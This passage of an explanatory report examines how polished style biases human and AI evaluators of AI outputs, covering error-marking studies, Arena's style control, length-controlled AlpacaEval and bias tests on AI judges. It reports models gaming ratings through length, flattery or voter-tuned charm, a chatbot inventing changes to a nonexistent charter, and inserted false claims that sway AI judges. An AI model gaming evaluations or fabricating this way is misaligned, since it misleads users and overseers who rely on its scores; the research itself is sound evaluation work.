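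Annotators' scores after marking errors ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as the experts' evaluation. Direct scores matched the experts' evaluation less closely. Marking errors by severity alone was about 32% faster than the experts' method, in which annotators must assign every error to a detailed category.

Annotators still missed many errors. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Annotators using the quicker method marked only 56% of these passages, although they gave the damaged translation a lower score 86% of the time. Some may have sensed a problem without locating it. A fluent error doesn't sound wrong, so evaluators could miss it even more often.

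Annotators were also inconsistent about what they marked. When they returned to the same translations two months later, only about 30% of their marks overlapped with their earlier ones, so a missing mark is weak evidence that a passage is correct.

Translators also have an advantage over most evaluators of AI answers because they have the original text in front of them. To mark errors in an answer to an open question, an evaluator needs knowledge or research, and one without either may mark only clumsy wording. A form used to judge accuracy should therefore separate factual errors from stylistic ones.

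### Separate criteria and checklists

Many rating forms ask for accuracy, relevance, clarity and tone separately. An evaluator who can reward good writing under "clarity" may feel less need to reward it under "accuracy". But evaluators may still let one quality influence their rating of another. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, irrelevance affected crowdworkers' ratings of accuracy.

The academics who rated chatbots for *Plausibility as Failure* had similar trouble. One gave an answer about a train journey the lowest score for relevance because it lacked a real timetable. Another gave it an average score for much the same reason, and a third gave it the highest score without comment. The scores differed partly because the "relevance" criterion did not specify what to look for.

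A rubric can replace such words with observable items. For example, evaluators can check whether an answer says to use a pressure canner rather than rate their impression of how safe its advice is. To assess completeness, Elangovan and colleagues recommend listing the facts that a good summary should contain and counting how many appear. With such a list, evaluators can notice omissions, which they would miss if they checked only the claims an answer makes.

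Rating items need careful wording because even a question that seems simple can be ambiguous. Elangovan and colleagues cite work by Pradhan and colleagues on the question "Is there a dog in this image?", which may leave annotators wondering whether a toy dog or a partly visible dog counts. Pradhan and colleagues suggest having workers find ambiguous cases first, then adding labelled examples of them to the instructions.

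A simpler rating form does not make evaluators check more carefully either. In the last round of *Plausibility as Failure*, the researchers replaced five-point scales with yes-or-no questions about errors. They then asked chatbots what had changed in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. One chatbot correctly responded that it could not find the charter but still listed changes to it. None of the evaluators reported this contradiction.

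A rubric also covers only the problems its author anticipates. If it omits botulism, an answer can satisfy every item and still give deadly advice. Bologna and colleagues suggest that checklists of risks might help evaluators notice missing warnings, but they did not test any. The case for rubrics with observable items is strong in principle, but these studies do not show how much such rubrics reduce the influence of polished writing on human ratings.

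### Criticism written by a model

An AI model can look for errors in an answer before an evaluator gives a verdict. Pointing out specific faults may weaken the halo effect when the answer otherwise makes a good impression. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment with language models trained to criticise summaries. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

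*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to computer code. The models caught more bugs than human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting bad criticisms.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) measured how professional translators respond to error marks made by another person or an automatic system. The translators could delete, change or add marks, and did not know where the existing ones came from. Each cell in the table gives the figure for Chinese-to-English translations first, then the figure for English-to-German.

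| Who made the original marks | Marks deleted | Marks kept unchanged | New marks added per 100 original marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 11%, 10% | 81%, 83% | 30, 41 |
| Another translator | 25%, 21% | 62%, 67% | 59, 55 |
| An AI system | 29%, 25% | 48%, 48% | 174, 202 |

Translators deleted the AI systems' error marks only slightly more often than another translator's, so false alarms were not a much bigger problem with AI. The larger weakness was that the AI systems missed many errors. People working from scratch had marked 2.7 times as many as the AI systems did, so an evaluator who looked only at the places the AI had marked would have overlooked most of the errors.

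Seeing the AI's marks still seems to have helped. Translators who started from them usually agreed better with a carefully reviewed set of human marks than translators who started without them, and they took slightly less time. The AI systems used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are now old, so current systems may miss fewer errors.

Riley and colleagues tested whether translators trusted the marks too much by adding false ones that labelled correct words as major errors. Translators kept 12.8% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 24.8% in English–German ones. Most translators rejected nearly all of them, but one kept 78.8%.

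These false marks were only labeled highlights. A written criticism also gives reasons, and a fluent but wrong explanation could be more convincing than a highlight. Evaluators may trust an AI-written criticism because it reads well, just as they might have trusted the original answer. Riley and colleagues' results do not show how often this happens. Developers could measure it by mixing persuasive but false criticisms with real ones and counting how many of the false ones evaluators accept.

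### Training evaluators

Training could teach people to look past fluent prose, but quick training has had little success. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people whether a person or GPT-3 had written a text. Untrained people did no better than chance. The researchers tried training people with detailed instructions, annotated examples and side-by-side comparisons, but the best average accuracy was only 55%, and training did not reliably help across kinds of text.

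This result is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 is long out of date and recognising who wrote a text is different from finding its mistakes. But it suggests that a few minutes of instruction on what AI writing looks like will not make someone an expert.

Later lessons about AI itself have had mixed results. Practice, and payment combined with immediate feedback, look more promising.

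Experience with a rating method does not guarantee thoroughness. Kocmi and colleagues hired annotators who had already worked with the experts' detailed method. These annotators marked an average of 0.53 errors per passage, while the experts in the earlier evaluation had marked 3.37 in the same passages. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups of annotators, though the software also differed.

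Elangovan and colleagues recommend testing evaluators on an "exam set" with known answers. This would identify evaluators who mark too few errors, but only if the exam resembles the real work. If all its wrong answers are clumsily written, evaluators can pass by judging fluency alone. The exam should therefore include fluent errors and awkward but correct answers, and evaluators should learn which answers they misjudged.

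### Rewriting every answer in one style

Another option is to remove differences in style before anyone rates the outputs. An editor or a language model rewrites each one in the same plain style, with similar formatting. Someone else checks that the facts, omissions and level of certainty have stayed the same. Evaluators then judge accuracy from the rewritten versions and readability from the originals.

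If the rewriting succeeds, evaluators cannot prefer one answer to another because of its prose. This approach is more attractive than a warning because evaluators don't have to notice their bias or know how large it is. But it doesn't make them better at finding errors, and they may still accept a false claim that reads as smoothly as a true one. Rewriting is therefore more useful for comparing answers than for deciding whether one is safe to use.

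The rewriting can easily change an answer's substance. A language model asked to tidy up the bean answer might correct the dangerous advice, and the original model would then get credit for the correction. It might also remove a justified expression of doubt.

No known study has measured whether rewriting AI outputs in one style makes human accuracy ratings more reliable. It is reasonable to infer that it would, because style has affected ratings in experiments. Researchers could test this by planting errors in polished and plain outputs, rewriting all the outputs in one style, and counting how many errors remained after rewriting and how many of those evaluators caught.

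### Measuring what people can do with an answer

Evaluators' opinions matter less when researchers can measure whether an output helped someone do a task. Researchers randomly assign people outputs from different models and record how long people take and how many mistakes they make. This limits the halo effect because a pleasant answer that leads to a wrong result still counts as a failure.

Elangovan and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people preferred a computer menu with two levels, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a single level. The experiment illustrates why asking people which version they like may not reveal which one works better, though it was not about fluent text.

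Rating outputs by task performance also lets evaluators credit good writing when it improves the result. The clarity of pump instructions should count if it helps a nurse set up the pump correctly, but not if it only makes the nurse more confident in the wrong setting.

This approach needs a task with a known correct result, and many AI outputs do not have one. It is also slower than collecting ratings, and Elangovan and colleagues warn that a badly designed interface can hide the benefit of a good model. Some outcomes are also too dangerous to observe directly. Researchers could ask readers of the bean answer how they would prepare the jars, but could not let them eat the beans and risk botulism.

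### A protocol for evaluating an answer

The procedures complement one another because they miss different faults. For example, evaluators can find a false statement in good prose by checking claims and a missing warning by using a checklist. The following sequence combines the procedures for evaluators who need to judge an answer's accuracy. It would suit a medical leaflet or a small sample of outputs used for preference training, but it is far too slow for visitors voting on a public leaderboard.

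No known experiment has tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for individual steps is mostly about agreement or errors found rather than the influence of fluency.

1. **Write a checklist before reading the answer.** Include the facts and warnings that a good answer must contain. *Inferred:* this should prevent a fluent answer from defining what counts as complete.

2. **Practise on answers with known errors.** Include fluent mistakes, and tell evaluators what they missed. *Partly tested:* feedback combined with payment helped people reject a chatbot's wrong answers to reasoning puzzles, but the puzzles were much easier to check than a long answer.

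3. **Split the answer into claims.** Compare the list with the original to make sure that it has kept important context. *Tested for agreement:* judging smaller units made evaluators' scores for faithfulness and correctness more consistent. Its effect on the influence of polish is still uncertain.

4. **Check the claims against a source.** Mark each one true, false or unsure, and do not skip any that could cause serious harm. *Tested for agreement:* annotators who had the same evidence usually reached the same verdict. That this reduces the influence of fluency is an inference.

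5. **Look at a model's criticisms.** Accept a criticism only after checking it. *Partly tested:* AI error marks helped translators, who saw them at the start. Waiting until evaluators have made their own checks is an inference, meant to stop them from looking only where the model found fault.

6. **Read the whole answer again.** Look for contradictions, misleading combinations of true claims and anything missing from the checklist. *Partly tested:* physicians agreed more about relevance when they judged whole answers, but they remained inconsistent about missing risks.

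7. **Score accuracy with the errors in view.** Decide beforehand which errors are serious enough to fail an answer. *Tested in translation:* marking errors first produced rankings closer to those of experts. Which errors should fail an answer depends on the harm they could do.

8. **Rate readability and tone separately.** If possible, ask someone else to do it. *Inferred:* a person who has not rated the style has one less score to keep consistent with their judgment of accuracy, but they will still have read the prose.

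## Adjusting scores for style after the ratings are collected

Checking claims and rewriting answers take too long for a leaderboard that collects millions of votes. Its operators can instead estimate how much style affected the votes and report how the AI models would compare if their answers had the same style. Voters still rely on style as much as before, but it affects the rankings less.

### A comparison model with a style term

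Arena turns votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB)

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The difference βA − βB is therefore the log-odds that A wins, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses. Analysts choose the strengths that make the actual votes most probable.

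If voters like long answers, a model that writes at length will get a higher β for it. To separate the two, analysts add a term for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ·z)

Here z is the standardised difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, and γ is how much each unit of z adds to the log-odds. Setting z to zero gives the adjusted win rate.

Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, so the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. A's answers are longer, with an average z of 0.5, and γ is also 0.5, so length accounts for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the log-odds. Subtracting it leaves 0.155, which is a win rate of about 54%. On the Elo scale, A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 27.

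Analysts can estimate γ from these two models only if the difference in length varies. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, analysts could not separate the effect of length from A's strength. Suppose z is 1 in half of the comparisons and 0 in the other half, and A wins 66% of the first half and 54% of the second. The log-odds are about 0.66 and 0.16, and the gap between them, about 0.5, is γ. A real leaderboard estimates γ from all pairs of models at once.

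In the rating formula, γ corresponds roughly to c, the effect of polish when evaluators are not prompted to scrutinize the outputs. The adjustment subtracts that effect from the scores but does not estimate d, because nobody has varied how carefully people vote.

### Style control on Arena

LMSYS, the research group where Arena began, introduced this adjustment as "style control" in *Does style matter?* (2024). The group measured each answer's length and counted its headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33).

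Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 on the standardised scale. A one-unit advantage in length would raise a 50% win rate to 56%. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. But when LMSYS excluded length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. A coefficient can therefore include the effect of another feature that analysts have not measured.

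The table shows how some models' overall ranks changed. Models could share a rank.

| AI model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model kept its place, but two small models that had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell well below it. On harder requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Moves of one or two places mean less, because models with similar scores can swap places by chance. Arena now publishes the best and worst ranks each model could plausibly have.

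### Tone, emojis and waiting time

The first version ignored tone, so a model could still gain votes by being cheerful. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added emoji count and each chatbot's tone to the adjustment. They had a Gemini model rate the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and told it to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the topic.

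Very positive responses won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones and 78% with negative ones, according to Arena. Positive tone still had a strong effect when the researchers left formatting out of the calculation. After the full adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose.

The fall of the Llama model is reassuring because there was independent reason to think its score was inflated. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which Arena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. If that customisation included making the model more charming, an adjustment for tone should lower its score.

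Other companies have adopted the same method. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Responses 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. With all three adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

People also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate the wait with more thorough work.

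### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge favoured long answers, so developers could raise a model's score by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

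Their calculation resembles Arena's, but it estimates a separate length effect for each AI model, includes a term for how hard each request is, and passes the length difference through a function that levels off, so a very long answer gains little from becoming longer. They then set the length difference to zero to get the *length-controlled win rate*.

To test the length adjustment, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when verbose, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment narrowed Claude 2.1's range less, from 9.2–24.4% to 18.2–30.3%. Claude 2.1 still scored considerably higher when asked for detail, perhaps because some of the detail was useful.

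The adjustment also changed the rankings. One version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, and its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Many open models trained with preference data fell, as one would expect if their developers had been optimising for a judge that scored longer answers higher.

After the adjustment for length, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = .07). Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking still reflected people's preference for longer answers. The closer match suggests that the adjustment removed length bias in the AI judge beyond what people have, but it cannot show that the adjusted ranking was free of the bias people do have.

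Developers can still influence an adjusted score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a model trained to follow length instructions, whose length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. The paper argues that many requests have no clear right length, and that evaluators should specify one and judge whether the model keeps to it. That would make length part of the task instead of something to adjust for afterwards.

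### What leaderboards do in 2026

Style control is still part of Arena's method. According to its *FAQ*, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because features, such as those for style control, are easy to add. LMArena's publicly released ranking code also includes the extension behind its style-controlled leaderboards.

Arena does not apply the same style adjustment to every leaderboard, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In August 2025, it noticed that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made unadjusted scores the default on the search leaderboard while it studied the difference. Chen and colleagues had planned to extend the adjustment for sentiment to all categories, but the changelog, which begins in July 2025, has no entry about this extension.

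In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases it had found in votes collected during ongoing conversations. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Correcting for position is much less controversial than correcting for length, because an answer's position doesn't affect its quality.

A month later, Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that uses signals from people's behaviour, such as whether they download a file, express disapproval or try again. These signals may reflect the work's usefulness better than votes do, but some still depend on a person's opinion, since someone might happily download a polished report with a serious error.

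### When length is part of the quality

The main objection to style control is that longer answers are often better. An answer about preserving green beans needs extra words to warn readers about botulism. If voters prefer it for the warning, the regression may attribute their preference to length and remove it from the model's adjusted score.

In the worked case, γ was 0.5. Suppose length itself contributes only 0.2 of this, and the other 0.3 comes from useful content that tends to appear in longer answers. A fair adjustment would then subtract 0.1 from A's log-odds instead of 0.25, leaving 0.305, or a win rate of about 58%. The standard adjustment gives 54%, about 4 points lower, because it also removes the effect of the useful content.

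LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains its steps may be both longer and better. Scale AI's adjustment for loading time has a similar problem, because models that spend longer thinking are slower. The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh when Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone. Yet thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on harder requests, so some of the extra time probably improved the answers.

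Tone can also be part of the task, since a polite reply is a worse answer when the user asks for an insult. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time on Arena, and Chen and colleagues suggest this is because some users make requests such as "Roast me."

To demonstrate an extreme version of the problem, Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, which is appropriate for a model that rarely answers the question. Without a safeguard, the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because the calculation attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Capping the estimated length effect reduced the rate to 12.2%, which is still far too high.

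Defenders of style control have a good reply to part of this objection. If A is a better model that also writes longer answers, βA captures its general superiority, because the estimate of γ depends mainly on how A does when its answers are longer or shorter than usual. The bias arises when A's longer answers are better than its own shorter ones, which is still likely but is a narrower problem than better models writing longer answers.

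They also reply that the adjusted ranking need not replace the original. LMSYS presented style control as a way to separate the effects of style and content. A reader who wants thorough answers can use the original ranking, and one who suspects padding can check how far a model falls after adjustment.

LMSYS also said it hoped to run randomised trials. For example, it could show voters either a short or a long version of the same answer, with the same facts in both. That would measure the effect of length itself, but no results from such a trial are known.

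### Features that nobody measured

An adjustment removes only the influence of the features it includes and of anything closely correlated with them. Suppose a model gains 0.3 in log-odds by praising the user, and its answers are otherwise identical to its rival's. The praise adds only a few words, so z is close to zero for length and formatting, and nearly all of the gain remains in the model's estimated strength. Unjustified confidence is even harder to catch, because it hardly changes an answer's length.

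Analysts can add any feature they can measure to the regression, as both LMSYS and Dubois and colleagues point out, and adjusting for sentiment revealed an influence that the first version had missed. But flattery is harder to measure than the number of headings, because someone has to judge whether an answer is flattering. An AI judge that does this may make mistakes. It would also have to distinguish flattery from deserved praise, and unjustified confidence from confidence that fits the evidence, which requires knowing whether the answer is right.

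Developers may also respond to the adjustment. If a leaderboard stops rewarding length but still rewards flattery, training a model to flatter becomes a relatively more effective way to raise its rank. Adjusting for more style features can therefore keep a leaderboard useful for a while, but it never makes the rankings independent of style.

### One person's judgment

Style control adjusts for the average effect of style across voters. If length strongly influences half of the voters (γ = 1) and has no influence on the other half (γ = 0), an adjustment based on the average of 0.5 is too small for the first half and too large for the second. Arena's experience with search shows that the effect of style also depends on what people are judging.

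Like any correction for polish, the adjustment also doesn't detect errors. If voters overlook a false claim, two answers with the same style can tie even though only one is safe.

Defenders can fairly answer that leaderboards are for comparing models, and that an average is enough for this. The same is true of some uses in preference training, where Dubois and colleagues suggest trying their correction. It could stop a reward model from giving padded answers higher scores, although the model would still learn from ratings that missed mistakes. But knowing the average effect of length on other people doesn't help a doctor check a single answer.

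The comparison model could still help test whether scrutiny changes people's judgments. Arena could ask a random half of its visitors to check one claim before voting, then estimate γ separately for each half. A lower γ among those who checked would suggest length influenced them less. But careful voters might notice more of the useful content in long answers, which would raise γ. To tell these effects apart, Arena would need pairs of answers that differ in length but contain the same facts.

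## Whether critical instructions reduce the same bias in AI judges

AI judges now do many of the evaluations of AI outputs that people once did. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge, and some human evaluators read a model's criticisms before giving a verdict. If an AI judge scores polished outputs too highly, the same bias can spread to rankings, models trained on its scores, and people who trust its assessments.

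AI judges can share people's preferences without feeling ease or pleasure. A model may acquire these preferences through preference training, or it may give high scores to text that resembles its training data. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) tested the second possibility using *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. For criteria that concern the writing itself, such as fluency, perplexity correlated more strongly with human ratings (0.51) than did the scores models gave when asked to rate the text (0.44).

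AI judges are also easier to experiment on than people, because a model can judge each version of an answer, polished or plain, with no memory of the other. A person who has read the polished version can't judge the plain one afresh.

### Papers rewritten to sound confident or hesitant

Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-Based Peer Review*, took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper once in confident language and once in hedged language, with instructions to leave the scope of the claims and the evidence unchanged. In one example, the confident version has "systematically induces" where the hedged one has "should plausibly induce".

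Six AI models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers treated 4.5 as the threshold for acceptance.

| AI reviewer | Average rating, confident | Average rating, hedged | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
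| Gemma 3 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models gave the confident version the higher rating more often than the lower one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 times as often for Claude. Gemini's ratings of the same paper varied a lot between attempts, so many of its changed decisions were probably due to chance.

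The average differences are small, but Claude's ratings were close to the threshold, so a 0.4-point difference changed many of its decisions. Gemma's difference was slightly larger but changed almost none, because it rated nearly every paper well above the threshold.

Further tests by Vasu and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers mainly penalise heavy hedging, although the researchers conclude that the reviewers reward confident rhetoric. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers. All six models rated the hedged versions below the originals, but only two rated the confident versions significantly above them. In tests with three of the models, adding hedges to confident papers lowered their ratings, and so did adding emphatic words to hedged papers.

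Some of this penalty may be reasonable, since authors who "attempt to assess" something seem to have achieved less than authors who "assess" it. An automated check of the rewrites' factual consistency with the originals gave the hedged versions 0.895 out of 1 and the confident versions 0.965. The gap shrank by more than half when the researchers removed the hedging and emphatic words from the comparison, so the rewrites probably changed the facts little but may have changed the strength of the claims.

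The researchers also varied the papers' vocabulary and sentence structure to resemble native or non-native English, while keeping the prose grammatical. This is closer to varying fluency. None of the six models significantly preferred either style, so AI judges evidently don't reward every kind of polish.

### Marking student essays

According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three universities. The models gave the same degree class as the human examiners for 63% of the essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. Unlike the examiners, all three models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary or had more complex sentences.

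The university's announcement does not give the size of these effects. Nobody rewrote the essays, so longer ones may simply have been better. But the examiners marked the same essays, so quality is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

The researchers also varied the instructions and chose the best prompt for each model using 153 of the essays. The simplest prompt told the model it was an experienced examiner. The most detailed gave it the full marking rubric and the expected spread of marks, and asked it to justify parts of its assessment before giving a mark. The models still gave too much weight to language, though the announcement does not report whether some prompts reduced the problem.

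The models also gave too many middling marks. They gave several points less than examiners did to essays the examiners marked at 75, and several points more to essays the examiners marked at 50. Telling the models to mark more harshly would bring their marks for weak essays closer to the examiners' but make their marks for the best essays even less accurate.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A common prompt for closer scrutiny asks AI judges to analyse the answers step by step before choosing one. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this prompt on 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and lists. Its preference score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. With no special instructions, the score ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a judge never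 declares a tie, a score of 0.76 means that it chooses the formatted answer 88% of the time.

Reasoning before judging reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 0.60. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4, including its preference for answers that were longer only because of padding. The last column shows how often the model agreed with people's choices in a separate set of 400 comparisons.

| Instructions to Claude Sonnet 4 | Preference for formatting | Preference for padding | Agreement with people |
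|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% |
| Reason first | 0.49 | 0.06 | 65.2% |
| Reason first and score with a rubric, with the answers in both orders | 0.73 | 0.14 | 69.5% |

Reasoning weakened the preference for formatting, but it moved Claude from slightly disliking padding to slightly liking it. The combined instructions produced the most agreement with people and the strongest preferences for formatting and padding. This may be because people like these features too, so a judge that shares their bias can agree with them more. With only 50 pairs of each kind, small changes in the preference scores are uncertain. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

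Reasoning helped more clearly in another test, which paired a better answer with a worse but superficially appealing one. When Claude reasoned first, it chose the better answer 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it did not. The gains for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were 3 to 4 percentage points and not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve.

*Reasoning models* are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, but this doesn't reliably protect them from misleading cues. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) inserted a false claim that most people preferred the worse of two answers. On one set of comparisons, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 73% to 37%. Of two non-reasoning models, the related DeepSeek-V3 fell from 70% to 25%, while GPT-4o fell only from 76% to 65%. DeepSeek-R1 was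 less affected on factual questions in four subjects, where the same kind of claim changed its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also found that a phrase suggesting careful thought, but containing no analysis, could sway a judge. When they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers, DeepSeek models became more likely to choose the second.

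More reasoning may also make little difference when a judge is already accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of models, prompts and other settings on a task where the judges were 96.5% accurate on average. Changing the models' reasoning effort affected neither their accuracy nor their strictness.

### Detailed rubrics and harsher marks

Murugadoss and colleagues tested whether detailed instructions made AI judges agree more with people. Across 34 criteria from eight existing datasets, a full rubric improved the correlation with human ratings by at most 4% overall. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was 0.414 when the prompt just asked about quality, 0.468 when it named the criterion, and 0.469 when it explained what each score meant. The small Llama 3 model's correlation rose more with the full rubric, from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3's fell from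 0.367 to 0.334.

Soumik's later results also show little benefit from a rubric alone. The rubric changed the five judges' agreement with people by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

Detailed instructions can make AI judges stricter without making them more accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found this in nine of ten models. Correlations can hide such a change, because subtracting 100 points from every score leaves the correlation the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), AI judges' average essay scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

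The peer-review study allows a more direct comparison between strictness and the effect of style. Vasu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 shorter versions of their instructions and had it review 126 of the papers again.

| Instructions | Average rating, confident | Average rating, hedged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Without the reviewer's responsibilities, review criteria and explanation of the rating scale | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
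| Also without the request for fair and substantive feedback | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |

The full instructions lowered both ratings by 0.3 points (e ≈ −0.3 in the rating formula) and left the difference between them unchanged (d ≈ 0). The result comes from only one model and one kind of style, but it is the clearest evidence here that stricter marking need not reduce the influence of style.

No known study has told an AI judge to be harsh and then measured how much style affects its judgments. Harshness could make the same bias more consequential. If an instruction lowered all of Gemma's ratings by 2.5 points, its average ratings would be about 4.7 for confident papers and 4.2 for hedged ones. The acceptance threshold would then lie between the two averages, and many papers could be rejected because of their hedging.

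Judging one criterion at a time might work better than judging everything at once with a long rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this method for its main tests, following earlier research that recommends it for avoiding halo effects. But good prose could still influence a judge's answer to a narrow question about accuracy.

### Telling a judge what to ignore

Soumik recommends telling AI judges to disregard formatting, but none of the nine strategies in the study was an instruction to do so. Vasu and colleagues tested the opposite by telling their reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had shown no significant preference between native and non-native writing, then favoured the native version 4.3 times as often as the non-native one. An instruction can therefore increase the influence of style, but this doesn't prove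 that an opposite instruction can remove it.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this by trying three remedies for other misleading cues. In the first, they warned the judge about four biases and told it how to resist each one. In the second, they asked it more generally to check its own reasoning for bias and adjust if necessary. In the third, they gave it worked examples of unbiased judgments. The table shows the average accuracy of five judges when a false claim about majority or expert opinion supported a wrong answer.

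| False claim and task | No claim | Claim, no remedy | Warning | Self-check | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion, comparing answers | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| Majority opinion, chemistry questions | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Expert opinion, comparing answers | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Expert opinion, chemistry questions | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

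In the first and last rows, the false claim lowered accuracy considerably, and the warning restored it to about its original level. That looks like a negative d. But when judges compared answers, the worked examples raised accuracy well above its original level, so they must have done more than cancel the claim's influence.

The remedies may have improved the judges' reasoning in general, or the judges may have learned to reject whichever answer the majority or the expert endorsed. Rejecting that answer would work well in the experiment, where it was always wrong, but badly elsewhere. The researchers did not report how the remedies affected accuracy when there was no false claim, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

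A fair test of a "disregard style" instruction should include well-written answers that are correct, to check whether the instruction makes the judge mark them down. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) ran a similar check on a model that was trained, rather than instructed, to resist bias. When an authority endorsed the correct answer, the trained model accepted it 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.7% without the training, so it had not simply learned to reject answers endorsed by an authority.

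It should also count changes in both directions. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) added various biasing cues to 4,504 comparisons. The cues turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct judgments into wrong ones and 291 wrong judgments into correct ones, so its overall accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points.

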